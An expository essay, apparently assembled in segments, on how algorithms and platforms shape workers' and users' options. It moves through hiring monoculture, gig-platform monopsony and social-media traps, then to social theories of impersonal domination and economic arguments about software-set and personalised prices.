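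Uber and Lyft pulled out of Austin, Texas, in May 2016 after voters upheld fingerprint checks for drivers. Several smaller apps took their place within weeks, including a non-profit called RideAustin. Uber and Lyft came back a year later, and RideAustin closed in 2020. This suggests that people can rebuild alternatives quickly while the dominant firms are away, but that it is harder to keep them running after those firms return.

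### One screening model, many employers

A job applicant whom one employer turns down can try another, but this helps less if both employers screen applicants with the same software. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called this algorithmic monoculture in 2021. They showed that employers can also lose from it, even if the shared software is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Firms that judge separately make different mistakes, so one may find a good candidate another missed.

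*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, a vendor that screened about 4.2 million applications for 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, the vendor trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees play from how random people in its database play. It reuses each applicant's results for any application within 330 days, so one poor result can count against someone for most of a year.

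The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each decision had been independent, with that same chance of rejection, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected for all four, and about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten would have been rejected for all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. Total rejection was also more common than predicted by the study's more careful baseline, which uses the rejection rate of each position.

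It is less clear how much of the excess is due to the shared vendor. Some applicants are weaker than others and would be rejected widely even if every recruiter judged alone. Bommasani and colleagues try to address this with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Total rejection was about as common in that experiment as chance predicts. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for the firms to agree on rejecting. The comparison therefore can't show what independent recruiters would have done with pymetrics's real applicants.

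In a simulation, the vendor ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Applicants could therefore reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere by applying for more positions. To bring that risk below 0.1%, an applicant would have had to apply for 25 positions of the kind that similar people sought, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even then, a recommendation only means that a person will see the application.

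Language models from different companies may still agree with one another. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models to choose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model after its initial training on text, and again after the further training that turns it into a usable assistant. The later versions were better at matching qualifications to the job, but they also agreed more, and the share of candidates whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. For the later versions, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because the further training made models less likely to choose older applicants. The models were fairly small, and an employer with hundreds of applicants does not choose between two at a time, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

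Raghavan has since criticised the worry he helped to raise. In Hedden and Raghavan (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, he and the philosopher Brian Hedden point out that a shared model does not reduce the number of jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and both rank them Ann, Bea, Cal. The first firm hires Ann, and the second then hires Bea, whom the first had passed over. Cal is left without a job, but one person would be left without a job whatever models the firms used. Calculations that show more people excluded under a shared model usually rely on the assumption that firms hire everyone above a fixed score, which means there are more jobs when the firms use different models.

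This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, but a weaker one about dependence, which concerns what a particular person can do next. Suppose the three compete again every year. Under one fixed ranking, Cal is jobless every time. If each firm instead drew up a new random ranking each year, the chance of Cal being jobless three years running would be one in 27. Hedden and Raghavan answer that firms often change their models, and a shared model that changed each year would give Cal new chances too. They add that bias in a single model is easier to find and correct. Both points hold only if somebody changes or inspects the model, and Cal, who may not know the vendor's name, can't make anyone do that.

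### What dependence does to pay

Economists have a measure for the effect of weak alternatives on wages. Monopsony is the power of a buyer, here an employer, to pay less because sellers have few other places to go. Let e be the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, meaning the percentage by which the work on offer rises when the firm raises pay by 1%. An employer that uses its power fully will pay

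wage = marginal product × e/(1 + e),

where the marginal product is what one more worker adds to the firm's revenue.

A firm with 100 workers on $20 an hour and e = 4 shows where the formula comes from. To hire one more worker, a 1% increase, the firm must raise pay by 0.25%, or 5 cents an hour. The new worker's pay costs about $20 an hour and the raise for the other 100 costs $5, so the firm hires her only if she adds at least $25 an hour. She gets $20 of that, or 80%. If e = 1, the firm must raise pay by 20 cents, which costs $20 across the existing workforce. It then hires her only if she adds at least $40, and she gets half of that.

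In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) estimated e for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short tasks for small sums. They used a large set of advertised tasks and five experiments that had varied pay at random, and both gave values of around 0.1. At that level the formula leaves workers 9% of what they produce. They may actually receive more, because the formula assumes that employers calculate the most profitable wage, and many probably just pick a round number. The low values are surprising because switching between tasks on the site seems to take almost no effort. Employers can evidently have power over pay without locking anybody in, perhaps because workers have different tastes in tasks or do not see the better ones.

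The newest estimate comes from *Outside Options and Labor Supply* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2026), which combined randomised changes in Uber drivers' pay with a natural experiment in which some drivers had access to a competing platform. Access to the competitor nearly doubled the elasticity of drivers' labour supply. It also cut the implied markdown, the share of their marginal product that drivers lose, from 68% to about 50%. A driver would therefore get about $5 of every $10 their work adds, instead of $3.20.

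Uber does not keep 68% of its fares. Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, explains why a ride-hailing firm might limit its share. If it pays drivers less, fewer of them work, so passengers wait longer and some go elsewhere. His model, which uses public data from around 2017, gives an elasticity of 4.27 and implies that Uber's power over drivers lowered their earnings by about 15%.

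Fisher's elasticity of 4.27 is far higher than the experimental estimates of 1 or less. He infers it from the commission Uber chose, assuming that Uber was maximising profit. But in 2017 Uber was losing billions of dollars in pursuit of growth, and his model will understate the power of a firm that holds its commission down to attract drivers. The experiments could overstate Uber's power, because drivers may respond more to a permanent difference in pay than to an experimental one. The effect of a rival is better supported, since it comes from comparing drivers with and without one.

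### Staying in something one would rather abolish

Users of a free service earn no wage from it, so economists often measure its benefit by asking how much money people would want in exchange for giving it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students this question about TikTok and Instagram, then asked it again for a case in which other students would close their accounts too. The students' answers could determine real payments for closing their accounts for four weeks. The researchers told them that the mass closure would go ahead if two thirds of students at their university signed up.

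| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave if the other participants were leaving too | $40 | $36 |
| Payment offered for all participants to leave, oneself included | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users who lose from the platform's existence | 64% | 48% |

The fall from $59 to $40 is a network effect, because TikTok is worth less when fellow students are not on it. The third row shows that the same people who wanted money to leave alone would, on average, pay for everyone to leave together.

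These answers are consistent. If a campus where no participant uses TikTok counts as zero, the average user puts the present situation at −$28. Leaving while the others stayed would make the student worse off by another $59, for a total of −$87, so the student is right to stay. But the decision to stay never involved a comparison with zero, because no student can bring that situation about alone. Continued use is therefore weak evidence of benefit. It shows that being on the platform is better than being the only one off it, and the platform itself may be what makes being off it so unpleasant. When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

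Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation apps to check whether students just enjoyed voting against phones or large technology companies. People did not want navigation apps to disappear. A driver without a map is no worse off because others have one. The students' fear of being left out could still be exaggerated, and a month without TikTok is easier to look forward to than to live through. Students put the chance that the mass closure of Instagram would happen at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely favoured it more. The published article, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), reports the same reversal, with a benefit on the usual measure and a loss once the effect on non-users is counted.

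A firm can profit from this arrangement by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from other makes of phone in green bubbles that some American teenagers treat as a stigma. In Emerson's terms, the firm has increased dependence by making the alternative worse, without improving its own product.

### What makes people less dependent

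Emerson listed four changes that would restore balance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party provides, find it elsewhere, make the stronger party want more from the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to them.

The best evidence concerns whether people can get what a system provides from somewhere else. One rival app raised Uber drivers' implied share of their marginal product from about a third to a half, and drivers can get this benefit by keeping both apps open. Cohen, Moon and Sinchaisri (2025) note that a lack of comprehensive data has kept researchers from learning much about how drivers divide their time between apps. Platforms can also make working for more than one firm expensive. A courier who makes 12 deliveries for one firm and 8 for another misses a bonus that either firm pays for 20 in a day.

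Switching systems is easier when people can take their data with them. The translator would gain from the first week if her ratings went with her and the rival's customers trusted them. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives workers a right to transfer their data, including ratings and reviews, but it is too new for anyone to have measured the effect. The closest test involved toll-free telephone numbers in the United States, which businesses gained the right to keep when changing supplier in 1993. The economist Brian Viard found in 2007 that AT&T cut its margins on toll-free services when the rule changed. Businesses that stayed with AT&T also benefited, because the company had to allow for the possibility that they would leave. Portable data would help the students less, since they can already save their videos but can't take their friends with them.

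For them, and for workers whom a platform can easily replace, the remaining course is to act together, which users can do through the data a system learns from. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues trained a model to recognise skills in tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés, and found that a very small group could steer its output by altering their résumés in an agreed way. In 2024, Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner tried a similar idea on a music recommender. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data placed a song at well-chosen points in their playlists, and it received up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often. Both tests ran on researchers' copies of the systems, where no operator was trying to filter the pattern out. The extra recommendations also came at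 the expense of other musicians, so the method redistributes attention without necessarily making users as a whole less dependent.

DoorDash couriers have tried something similar on the live system with #DeclineNow, a campaign that urged them to refuse any order paying under $7 in the hope that the program would learn to offer more. A courier who accepts a $5 order earns $5 but weakens the campaign, which is the same problem the students faced. Fisher suggests a more formal approach that no platform has tried, in which drivers vote on the commission. In his model, drivers would choose the rate that is best for the whole market, provided passengers have good alternatives, and capping the commission at that rate would raise hourly pay by 14%.

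People who work alone through an app may not know that others share their position. In *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities*, de Jong, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) showed 236 online workers five statements about gig work that the researchers regard as myths, and 227 agreed with at least one. That number is somewhat inflated, because one of the statements, that gig workers can make a living at hours that suit them, is true of some. Others are false for most gig workers, such as the statement that they have the usual rights to a minimum wage and collective bargaining. Reading a counterargument made participants less likely to agree. Even better-informed workers often keep quiet about pay and tactics in online forums, where the readers include their competitors and possibly the platform.

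## How have social theorists explained control that nobody exercises?

Couriers who keep quiet about pay online, in case rivals are reading, are responding to a pressure that no manager created. Social theorists explained such pressures long before apps existed, and one example is enough to compare their explanations. An app offers a courier £6 a trip at seven in the evening, when many people are ordering dinner, and £3 a trip at nine. She would rather stop at nine, but she rides until eleven, although nobody tells her to.

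### Need in place of force

Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), attributed this kind of control to workers' lack of property. Peasants with land could feed themselves, so a lord who wanted their labour had to threaten them. Wage workers have no land or workshop, so they can live only by selling their labour to someone who does. The owner does not need to threaten them, because they come looking for work.

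In Marx's account, though, force came first. Landowners drove English people off the land, and the state then punished them for having no work. A law of 1547 made anyone who refused to work the slave of the person who reported them. Elizabethan law let magistrates fix wages, with ten days in prison for an employer who paid more and 21 days for a worker who took it. Parliament repealed the wage laws in 1813. By then, Marx argued, employers no longer needed them, because workers depended on wages and had grown up thinking of this as natural. The "dull compulsion of economic relations" had largely replaced direct force, which the state used only in exceptional cases. The Danish philosopher Søren Mau (2021), in *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, translates the phrase as "mute compulsion", which is closer to the German.

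Marx also explained why wages don't rise so high that workers can do without employers. As Mau summarises the argument, growing firms compete for workers and push wages up. Higher wages slow growth, so firms hire fewer people. The unemployed then compete for jobs, and wages fall again. The cycle keeps wages within a range that nobody chose.

Many economists would answer that the courier's choice is still voluntary. Milton Friedman wrote that a household can always produce for itself, so it will trade only if it gains. Mau (2019), in *Mute Compulsion*, replies that this assumes people can live outside the market, and wage workers can't. His point holds even without monopsony. If fifty delivery firms competed in the courier's town, none could pay her much less than the others and she could leave any of them, but she would still have to work for one.

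The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued in 1923 that a hungry person accepts an employer's terms because the law forbids her to take food that belongs to someone else. On this view, mute compulsion is just an indirect form of force. Mau agrees that the state guarantees property and that violence always remains in the background, but he thinks the two work differently. The police protect the supermarket from everyone in the same way, so the courier's rent, not their presence, explains why she is out riding at ten. Mau's answer explains the mechanism well, but Hale's point still matters for responsibility. Legislators decide which needs people can meet without working, and a more generous housing benefit would weaken the compulsion without any change to the app.

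### Competition among the owners

Mau calls the power of owners over workers vertical, and the power of competition over everyone in the market, including owners, horizontal. Suppose a firm charges £5 for a delivery, pays the courier £4, spends 80p on other costs and keeps 20p. A rival cuts its couriers' pay to £3.50 and its price to £4.50, and also keeps 20p. If the first firm still charges £5, it will lose customers. If it matches the rival's price without cutting pay, it will lose 30p on every order. Even a generous owner will eventually have to cut pay or close the firm.

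The rival's price cut works only if couriers will ride for £3.50, and they might refuse if they could all live without delivery work. Mau therefore insists on both kinds of power. A market can govern a whole society only where most people have to sell their labour. But a class without property isn't enough to create such a market, because someone could put them to work without buying and selling what they make.

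Both kinds of power are what Mau calls economic power, which works on people's surroundings. Most theorists have reduced power to violence, which works on people's bodies, and ideology, which works on how they understand the world. The courier may think the app is unfair and fear nobody at the firm, but she will still ride at nine if that is how she can pay the rent. Someone who looks after the courier's children at home without a wage depends on her income from the same £3 trips. Mau therefore defines class by whether people have their own means of living, so the class without them includes many people who never meet an employer.

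Competition also pushes firms to reorganise work. Marx distinguished formal subsumption, in which an employer takes over a job as it stands, from real subsumption, in which the employer reorganises it. A courier who finds her own customers, sets her prices and knows the streets could leave a firm and carry on alone. If an app does all of this for her, she only does the riding, which earns nothing without the app. The firm has used its power over her to make her more dependent on it, and Mau sees this circularity as one reason capitalism survives its crises.

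### Domination without a dominating class

The historian Moishe Postone argued in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) that people in a capitalist society are dominated above all by abstract standards that their own work creates, especially how much anyone must produce in an hour. He considered the power of owners secondary.

He compared the process to a treadmill. Suppose couriers deliver two orders an hour at £6 each, bringing in £12. One firm finds a way for its couriers to deliver three, which brings in £18 at the old price. Other firms copy the method, and competition pushes the price down to £4. It now takes three deliveries an hour to bring in £12, and anyone who still makes two gets £8. Nobody wanted a faster pace for the same money, and no firm could have prevented it alone.

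Postone based his argument on Marx's theory that labour determines value, which few economists accept, but ordinary price competition is enough to produce the treadmill. The treadmill also benefits customers, who now pay £4 for what used to cost £6. Couriers benefit in the same way when they buy things that other workers produce faster. This kind of treadmill has made most people in rich countries much better off, which is partly why Friedrich Hayek could praise submission to impersonal market forces.

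If Postone is right, removing the owners won't remove the pressure. He pointed to the Soviet Union, which abolished private capitalists but kept wage labour and the drive for output. Mau objects that Postone and similar writers play down class, although the market's hold over everyone depends on workers having nothing but wages to live on.

Worker cooperatives offer a partial test, because they sell in the same markets as other firms but have no separate owners. In 2006 the economists John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi compared the two kinds of firm in Italy, using 13 years of records. Wages in the cooperatives were 14% lower on average and varied more, while employment was steadier. So cooperatives still faced market pressure, as Postone would expect, but ownership also mattered, because they responded by varying pay instead of cutting jobs. The comparison is suggestive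 at best, since cooperatives may also attract different workers and operate in different trades.

Degen (2025), in *Mind Control Without Controller*, applies a similar reading of Marx to social media. Platforms make their money from advertising, so they need people to stay, and they rank posts by how much reaction each one provokes. For Degen, the market and the networked computer are both feedback systems that steer people without anyone in control, and the need for profit in effect determines the code. This explains why competing platforms have built such similar feeds, but it explains less about any particular feed. Rankings designed by outsiders increased the time people spent on X, so the need for profit had not determined which ranking X used. Degen grants that platforms have some freedom to change their algorithms, and that such an abstract account leaves out workers' resistance.

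### How labour came to be for sale

Marx and Postone mostly describe a market society that already exists. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi asked how people had built one. He defined a commodity as something people produce to sell. Bread fits this definition, but labour and land don't, because labour is what people do with their lives and land is part of nature. Polanyi called labour, land and money fictitious commodities.

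When the price of bread falls, bakers bake less, which helps stop the price from falling further. A labour market lacks this check, because when wages fall there are just as many people as before, and some of them have to work longer to cover the rent.

Polanyi argued that creating such a market took deliberate political action. Britain had one only after 1834, when Parliament restricted poor relief for people able to work. Attempts to protect people from the market then came from many directions, often without a plan. Factory laws limited working hours, tariffs sheltered farmers, and central banks softened financial shocks. Polanyi called this combination of expanding markets and protective reaction the double movement.

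Historians have criticised parts of Polanyi's evidence. Fred Block and Margaret Somers argued in 2003 that his account of poor relief before 1834 relied too heavily on a royal commission whose members had already decided against such relief. Others object that he wrote as if society could defend itself like a person, when particular groups had to organise and could lose. His defenders can reply that he never promised a happy outcome, since he saw fascism as one of the reactions. The EU's Platform Work Directive looks like a small case of the protective half of the movement, and the governments that missed its deadline show that the reaction is not automatic.

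Polanyi's history shows that control nobody exercises can still depend on laws that people made. Nobody decides that the courier must ride at nine, but identifiable people passed the laws that make her depend on wages, and others could amend them.

### Commands and interests

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defines power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever makes this possible. This definition is very broad, so he also defines a narrower relation, domination (*Herrschaft*), as the probability that particular people will obey a command.

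In an older manuscript, which his widow published in *Economy and Society*, Weber had used "domination" more broadly and divided it into two types. Domination by authority rests on a right to command and a duty to obey, as with a prince or a father. Domination through a constellation of interests rests on a strong position in the market, above all a monopoly. A large bank can impose terms on borrowers who need credit without claiming any right to their obedience. They comply because it is in their interest. Weber added that this type can feel more oppressive than authority, because rules usually limit authority. Drivers may find the app oppressive in this way when they have to guess why it has stopped offering them trips.

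Weber's later definition of domination excludes the monopolist. Even if a big bank can force other banks into a cartel, he writes, it dominates them only if it can also give them orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contain. He kept the definition strict because a concept that covers every kind of influence would include skill in debate and sexual attraction. However, the word then no longer applies to many of the people with the least choice. Weber qualifies this by admitting that the transition from economic power to domination is gradual, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery.

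An app can combine the two types on one screen. It relies on the courier's interests when it lowers the rate to £3 and waits for her response, but it gives an order when it requires her to photograph the parcel at the door or lose her account. A court deciding whether she is an employee will look mainly for orders, so a firm has a legal reason to use prices instead when they can get the same result.

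Weber's approach also allows power to be measured. Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, stresses that Weber defined power as a probability, which makes it a matter of degree. If 80% of couriers accept a £3 trip in a town with one app, but only 30% do where three apps compete, the difference roughly measures how much power the monopoly gives the firm.

But Anter also shows how closely Weber tied power to somebody's will. In a town with fifty small delivery firms, no firm can impose its will on the courier, so by Weber's definition nobody has much power over her, even though she may still be riding for £3. Weber saw the difficulty and elsewhere called the condition of workers under capitalism "masterless slavery", but his formal definitions don't cover it.

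### Changing the game instead of the players

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Michel Foucault described how prisons, schools and factories trained people through timetables, drill and constant observation. Four years later, in lectures on Chicago school economists, he described a way of governing that changes the rules of the game and lets the players respond, without trying to change their characters. One of his examples was a proposal that the authorities try to keep illegal drugs expensive for new users, to deter them, and cheap for addicts, who will pay anything and may steal to do so. Nobody has to reform or even watch the users, as long as they respond to prices.

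In a 1982 essay, Foucault defined power in general as shaping the field of other people's possible actions. The courier's rate works this way. The firm offers £6 at seven and £3 at nine, and roughly the right number of couriers turn up, without a manager ordering twenty to start and later sending ten home. The couriers must be free to choose, because the method depends on each of them comparing the rate with whatever else she could be doing.

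Foucault also thought that such government encourages people to see themselves as small businesses. A courier who tracks her earnings per mile and blames herself for a bad evening has accepted a view of her position that suits the firm. Marx and Mau would call that view ideology and treat it separately from economic power, while for Foucault it is part of how the prices influence her.

The philosopher Nancy Fraser objected in 1981 that Foucault found power in every relationship but offered no standard for condemning any of it. If she is right, his account gives no reason to object to the firm's rates but not to a union's strike fund, since both shape what couriers can do. In a 1984 interview, Foucault distinguished power relations that people can resist and reverse from states of domination, in which the relation has become fixed. Critics can use this distinction to examine whether couriers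 can change the rules in return. It doesn't explain why people ought to be able to, and Foucault never offered a full answer.

Gilles Deleuze, a friend of Foucault's, argued in 1990 that confinement was giving way to continuous adjustment. His "Postscript on the Societies of Control" compares the old institutions to moulds that give people a fixed shape, and the new controls to a mould that changes from moment to moment. The factory paid a settled wage, while the modern company varies pay through bonuses and contests. He borrowed Félix Guattari's image of a city where residents open barriers with electronic cards that may not work on a given day or between certain hours. Deleuze thought the barrier mattered less than the computer that tracks where everyone is. An app that changes its rates every hour and its bonus targets every day comes close to what he described.

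Deleuze's essay is only a few pages long and contains almost no evidence. It claimed that confinement was in decline, but the number of people in American prisons and jails roughly doubled in the two decades after he wrote it. He did allow that older methods might return in a new form. Firms seem able to use older and newer methods together, since some warehouses combine fixed shifts with constantly updated targets.

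Recent writers on algorithms often combine these accounts. Airoldi (2023), in *Computational authority in platform society*, starts from Weber's definition and distinguishes four kinds of power that machine-learning systems have over people: opaque coercion, computational authority, structural conditioning and data-driven governmentality. "Governmentality" is Foucault's word for the art of governing conduct. Such lists are useful because one app can combine several kinds of power, but they don't show which kind matters most in a given case.

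### The courier at nine o'clock

One way to separate the explanations is to change a single fact about the courier's situation and ask what each would predict.

| Change | Marx and Mau | Weber | Foucault |
|---|---|---|---|
| She receives enough to live on without working | The compulsion ends, and she rides only if she wants to | The firm's hold weakens, because she needs its money less | The rates still influence when she rides, if she wants extra money |
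| A second app opens and pays about the same | Little changes, because she must still work for one of them | The first firm loses its monopoly and much of its hold | Two firms now steer her instead of one |
| The rate stays at £4.50 all evening | Little changes, because she needs the money as much as before | Little changes, because the firm is still the only one | The hourly steering stops |

The rows cover different questions, and much of the apparent disagreement between the theorists comes from treating them as one. Marx and Mau best explain why she does paid work at all, Weber why she accepts this firm's terms, and Foucault why she is out at seven rather than at four.

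There is some evidence for each row. In 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported on a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that got $50 a month, and their employment rate was two percentage points lower. Need evidently affects how much people work, but the effect was modest. The payments were temporary and too small to live on, so they weakened the compulsion to work without removing it. A larger, permanent income might have a different effect.

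The evidence on rivals is stronger, since access to a competing platform clearly raised the share of their marginal product that Uber drivers were estimated to keep. This fits Weber better than a strict reading of Marx, although Mau could point out that they were still working as drivers. For the third row, the outage that hid Uber's surge map from some drivers showed that prices steer people once they are at work.

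Mau calls power "impersonal" in four senses, and the courier's case doesn't fit all of them as a textbook market would. The power belongs to a social logic instead of a person, it binds workers to no particular employer, nobody in particular exerts some of its effects, such as price movements, and it acts on people's surroundings. The last sense, acting on surroundings, fits the app well. The second, having no particular employer, fails in a town with only one app. The third also fits poorly because, unlike the price of wheat, which nobody sets, the rate that fell to £3 was set by a firm.

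### Do abstractions act?

In the interview *On the Economic Power of Capital* (Mau and de Camps Mora, 2023), Mau denies that capital has agency, although sentences such as "capital forces firms to expand" seem to treat it as an actor. People act, and the relations between them produce patterns, including capital, that belong to none of them individually, much as a traffic jam has properties that no car has.

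This reply works only if the writer can restate the claim in terms of people and their reasons. The example of the two delivery firms meets this condition, because one manager cuts a price, customers switch, and another manager cuts pay to stay in business. Mau is less careful when he describes an economic crisis as capital trying to escape its own shadow, but his argument can still be restated. Bankrupt firms sell their machines cheaply, the survivors' costs fall, and people who have lost their jobs accept lower wages, so profits recover. Some of Degen's remarks about capitalists as zombies of capital's movement can't be restated this way, so they remain metaphors and don't explain how the control works.

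### Could evidence count against them?

A theory that explains falling pay by competition for customers, and rising pay by competition for workers, risks explaining any outcome. Marx's thinking about crises shows this risk. According to Mau, Marx expected the next big crisis to bring a revolution, but when the crash of 1857 didn't, he began to treat crises as a normal part of how capitalism renews itself. He was right to change his mind, but in his new theory, both booms and slumps kept the system going.

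Mau invites the same complaint when he says that he studies the core of capitalism rather than any particular country. He does this so that defenders can't answer that some other kind of capitalism would be better. But if capitalism by definition includes a class of people who must sell their labour, then the claim that it compels them is true by definition. Evidence can't refute that claim, and we can't use it to judge how strong the compulsion is in Denmark or in Delhi.

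The narrower claims are testable. Marx held that the number of surplus workers would grow in the long run, but Mau rejects this claim because it rests on doubtful assumptions. Mute compulsion implies that people with other means of living will refuse bad work more often, and horizontal power implies that firms under strong competition will treat workers more alike than firms under weak competition. If both predictions were false, little of the theory would remain. The first prediction has some support, but ordinary economics makes it too, so that support can't show that Marx's explanation is better. Foucault and Deleuze mostly described ways of governing and made few testable predictions.

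### Who benefits?

Impersonal explanations of control can be convenient for the people who profit from it. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote that he would be the last to hold individuals responsible for the conditions that had shaped them, and that he treated capitalists only as personifications of economic categories. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital* examines Mau's and Michael Heinrich's readings of Marx and discusses how much responsibility capitalists still bear. The same question arises about a firm's responsibility when it tells couriers that the algorithm set their pay.

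Dolata (2022) argues in *Platform Architectures* that platform companies do exercise control. They write the rules of the spaces they run, control what happens there and have exclusive access to the data, so they are more like a market's owner than a trader in it. Lyft's guaranteed share for drivers, which no law required, showed how much freedom such a company can have. The guarantee also helped to attract drivers, so competition can sometimes push a firm towards better terms.

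Mau would reply that naming beneficiaries is compatible with explaining the system. In the interview with de Camps Mora, he says that a well-meaning capitalist can pay workers well only as far as this doesn't threaten the firm's position in the market. This limit depends on the firm's margin. The delivery firm that made 20p an order could not match its rival's price without cutting pay. If it had made 80p, it could have cut its price by 50p, left pay at £4 and still made 30p, so competition would not have been the reason for a pay cut.

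## Does the economists' defence of market prices cover prices set by software?

Economists based their main arguments for markets on prices that no single firm sets, such as the price of wheat, so the premises of those arguments need checking again when a seller's software sets the price.

### Self-interest and its limits

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that we get our dinner because the butcher, the brewer and the baker make money by feeding us, whether or not they care about us. A baker who wants more money has to bake bread that people like at a price they will pay, or they will go to the baker across the road. The argument depends on competition, since a baker without a rival could make more money by charging more for worse bread.

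Adam Smith claimed only that a merchant who pursues his own gain frequently serves society. He also warned that people in the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in some scheme to raise prices, and he assumed that they would have to meet to arrange one.

### Prices that nobody sets

Friedrich Hayek added an argument about knowledge in 1945, using tin as his example. Suppose a mine closes and the price of tin rises from £20 to £25 a kilo. A can maker who can replace a kilo of tin with £22 worth of aluminium will switch. A solder maker whose cheapest substitute costs £40 will keep buying tin. The remaining tin goes to the users who would have to spend the most to replace it, and none of them needs to know about the mine. To get the same result, a planner would have to collect facts about every mine and workshop, including many that nobody writes down, such as a foreman's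 feel for what his machines can take.

Hayek also made a political argument for market prices. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that people in a complex society must submit to the impersonal forces of the market because the only alternative is the arbitrary power of other people. When expensive flour ruins a baker, for example, nobody has singled him out. The choice is less stark than Hayek made it, since a minimum wage restricts the market without putting anyone under an official's personal orders. Still, his argument supports market prices only as long as those prices are not someone's decision about the people they affect.

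### The first welfare theorem

In the early 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave Smith's idea a mathematical form. They called an allocation Pareto efficient if no other feasible allocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The first welfare theorem states that when supply equals demand in every market, the result is Pareto efficient, provided that:

- nobody is large enough to influence a price, and everyone faces the same prices;
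- everything people care about has a market, so no trade helps or harms an outsider without payment;
- buyers and sellers know what they are trading;
- everyone would always like a little more of something.

The proof is short if we leave out production. Let p be the prices, eᵢ the goods that person i starts with, and xᵢ the goods they would have under another allocation that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Anyone who would be better off must be unable to afford the new goods, or they would have bought them already, so p·xᵢ > p·eᵢ. For everyone else, p·xᵢ ≥ p·eᵢ, because if the new goods were cheaper they could have bought them and had money left for something extra. Adding these up, the new goods cost more in total than the goods people started with. But they are the same goods in different hands, so their total cost must be equal, and therefore no such allocation can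 exist.

The theorem implies very little about who gets what. If one person owns all the bread and the others have nothing he wants, it is efficient for him to keep every loaf while they starve. A second theorem partly addresses this problem. Under some further conditions, a society can reach any efficient allocation through markets if it first redistributes what people own. Neither theorem justifies the incomes that a particular market produces. Both also take tastes as given, so they offer no guidance when a feed has helped to form those tastes.

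### Could a computer do the market's job?

Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners without market prices for machines and materials could not tell which way of making something was cheapest. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could imitate the market by raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus. In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), Lange wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age.

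Cosma Shalizi estimated in 2012 how long the computation would take. With the standard methods, the time to solve a linear plan grew roughly as the number of quantities to the power 3.5. Shalizi generously allowed one second for a plan with 12 million products, about as many as Soviet planners had counted. But a coat in Moscow in January is little use to someone in Tashkent in July, so a plan also needs to distinguish products by place and date. With a thousand combinations of place and date for each product, the plan has 12 billion quantities and takes 1,000^3.5 times as long, or about a thousand years.

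Better methods have weakened this objection. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song found an algorithm whose exponent is about 2.37, which in theory would cut the thousand years to about five months. A faster algorithm does not answer Shalizi's other objections. Real production has economies of scale that a linear plan ignores, and somebody must make the political choice of what the plan should maximise. He didn't conclude that existing markets find the best allocation either.

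Lange's idea works on a small scale inside firms. Lyft's dispatch program assigns cars by calculation, without an auction. Unlike a whole society, Lyft has the data and a single objective, but it still has to sell its rides in a market.

### A price for one buyer

When software sets one price for everybody, as at a petrol station, the price is still public. A personalised price depends on data about the buyer, and other buyers may never see it. The proof of the welfare theorem adds up the value of everyone's goods at the same prices, so it doesn't apply to personalised prices. The result can still be efficient. Suppose an item costs a shop £5, and three customers would pay at most £10, £20 and £30 for it. The most profitable single price is £20, which the first customer won't pay. With personalised prices, the shop could sell to all three at a profit.

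| | One price of £20 | A price for each customer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who would pay £10 | does not buy | pays £10, gains nothing |
| Customer who would pay £20 | pays £20, gains nothing | pays £20, gains nothing |
| Customer who would pay £30 | pays £20, gains £10 | pays £30, gains nothing |
| Shop's profit | £30 | £45 |
| Total gain | £40 | £45 |

With personal prices, everyone who values the item above its cost gets it, so nothing goes to waste. The shop takes the entire gain.

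No real seller knows each customer's limit exactly, but Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra came close to testing pricing at that limit in 2023, using prices that the recruitment site ZipRecruiter had varied at random among its business customers. They estimated that personalised prices would bring in 19% more profit than the best single price and reduce customers' total benefit by 23%. More than 60% of customers would pay less than under the single price, but those who would pay more would lose more in total than the others would save.

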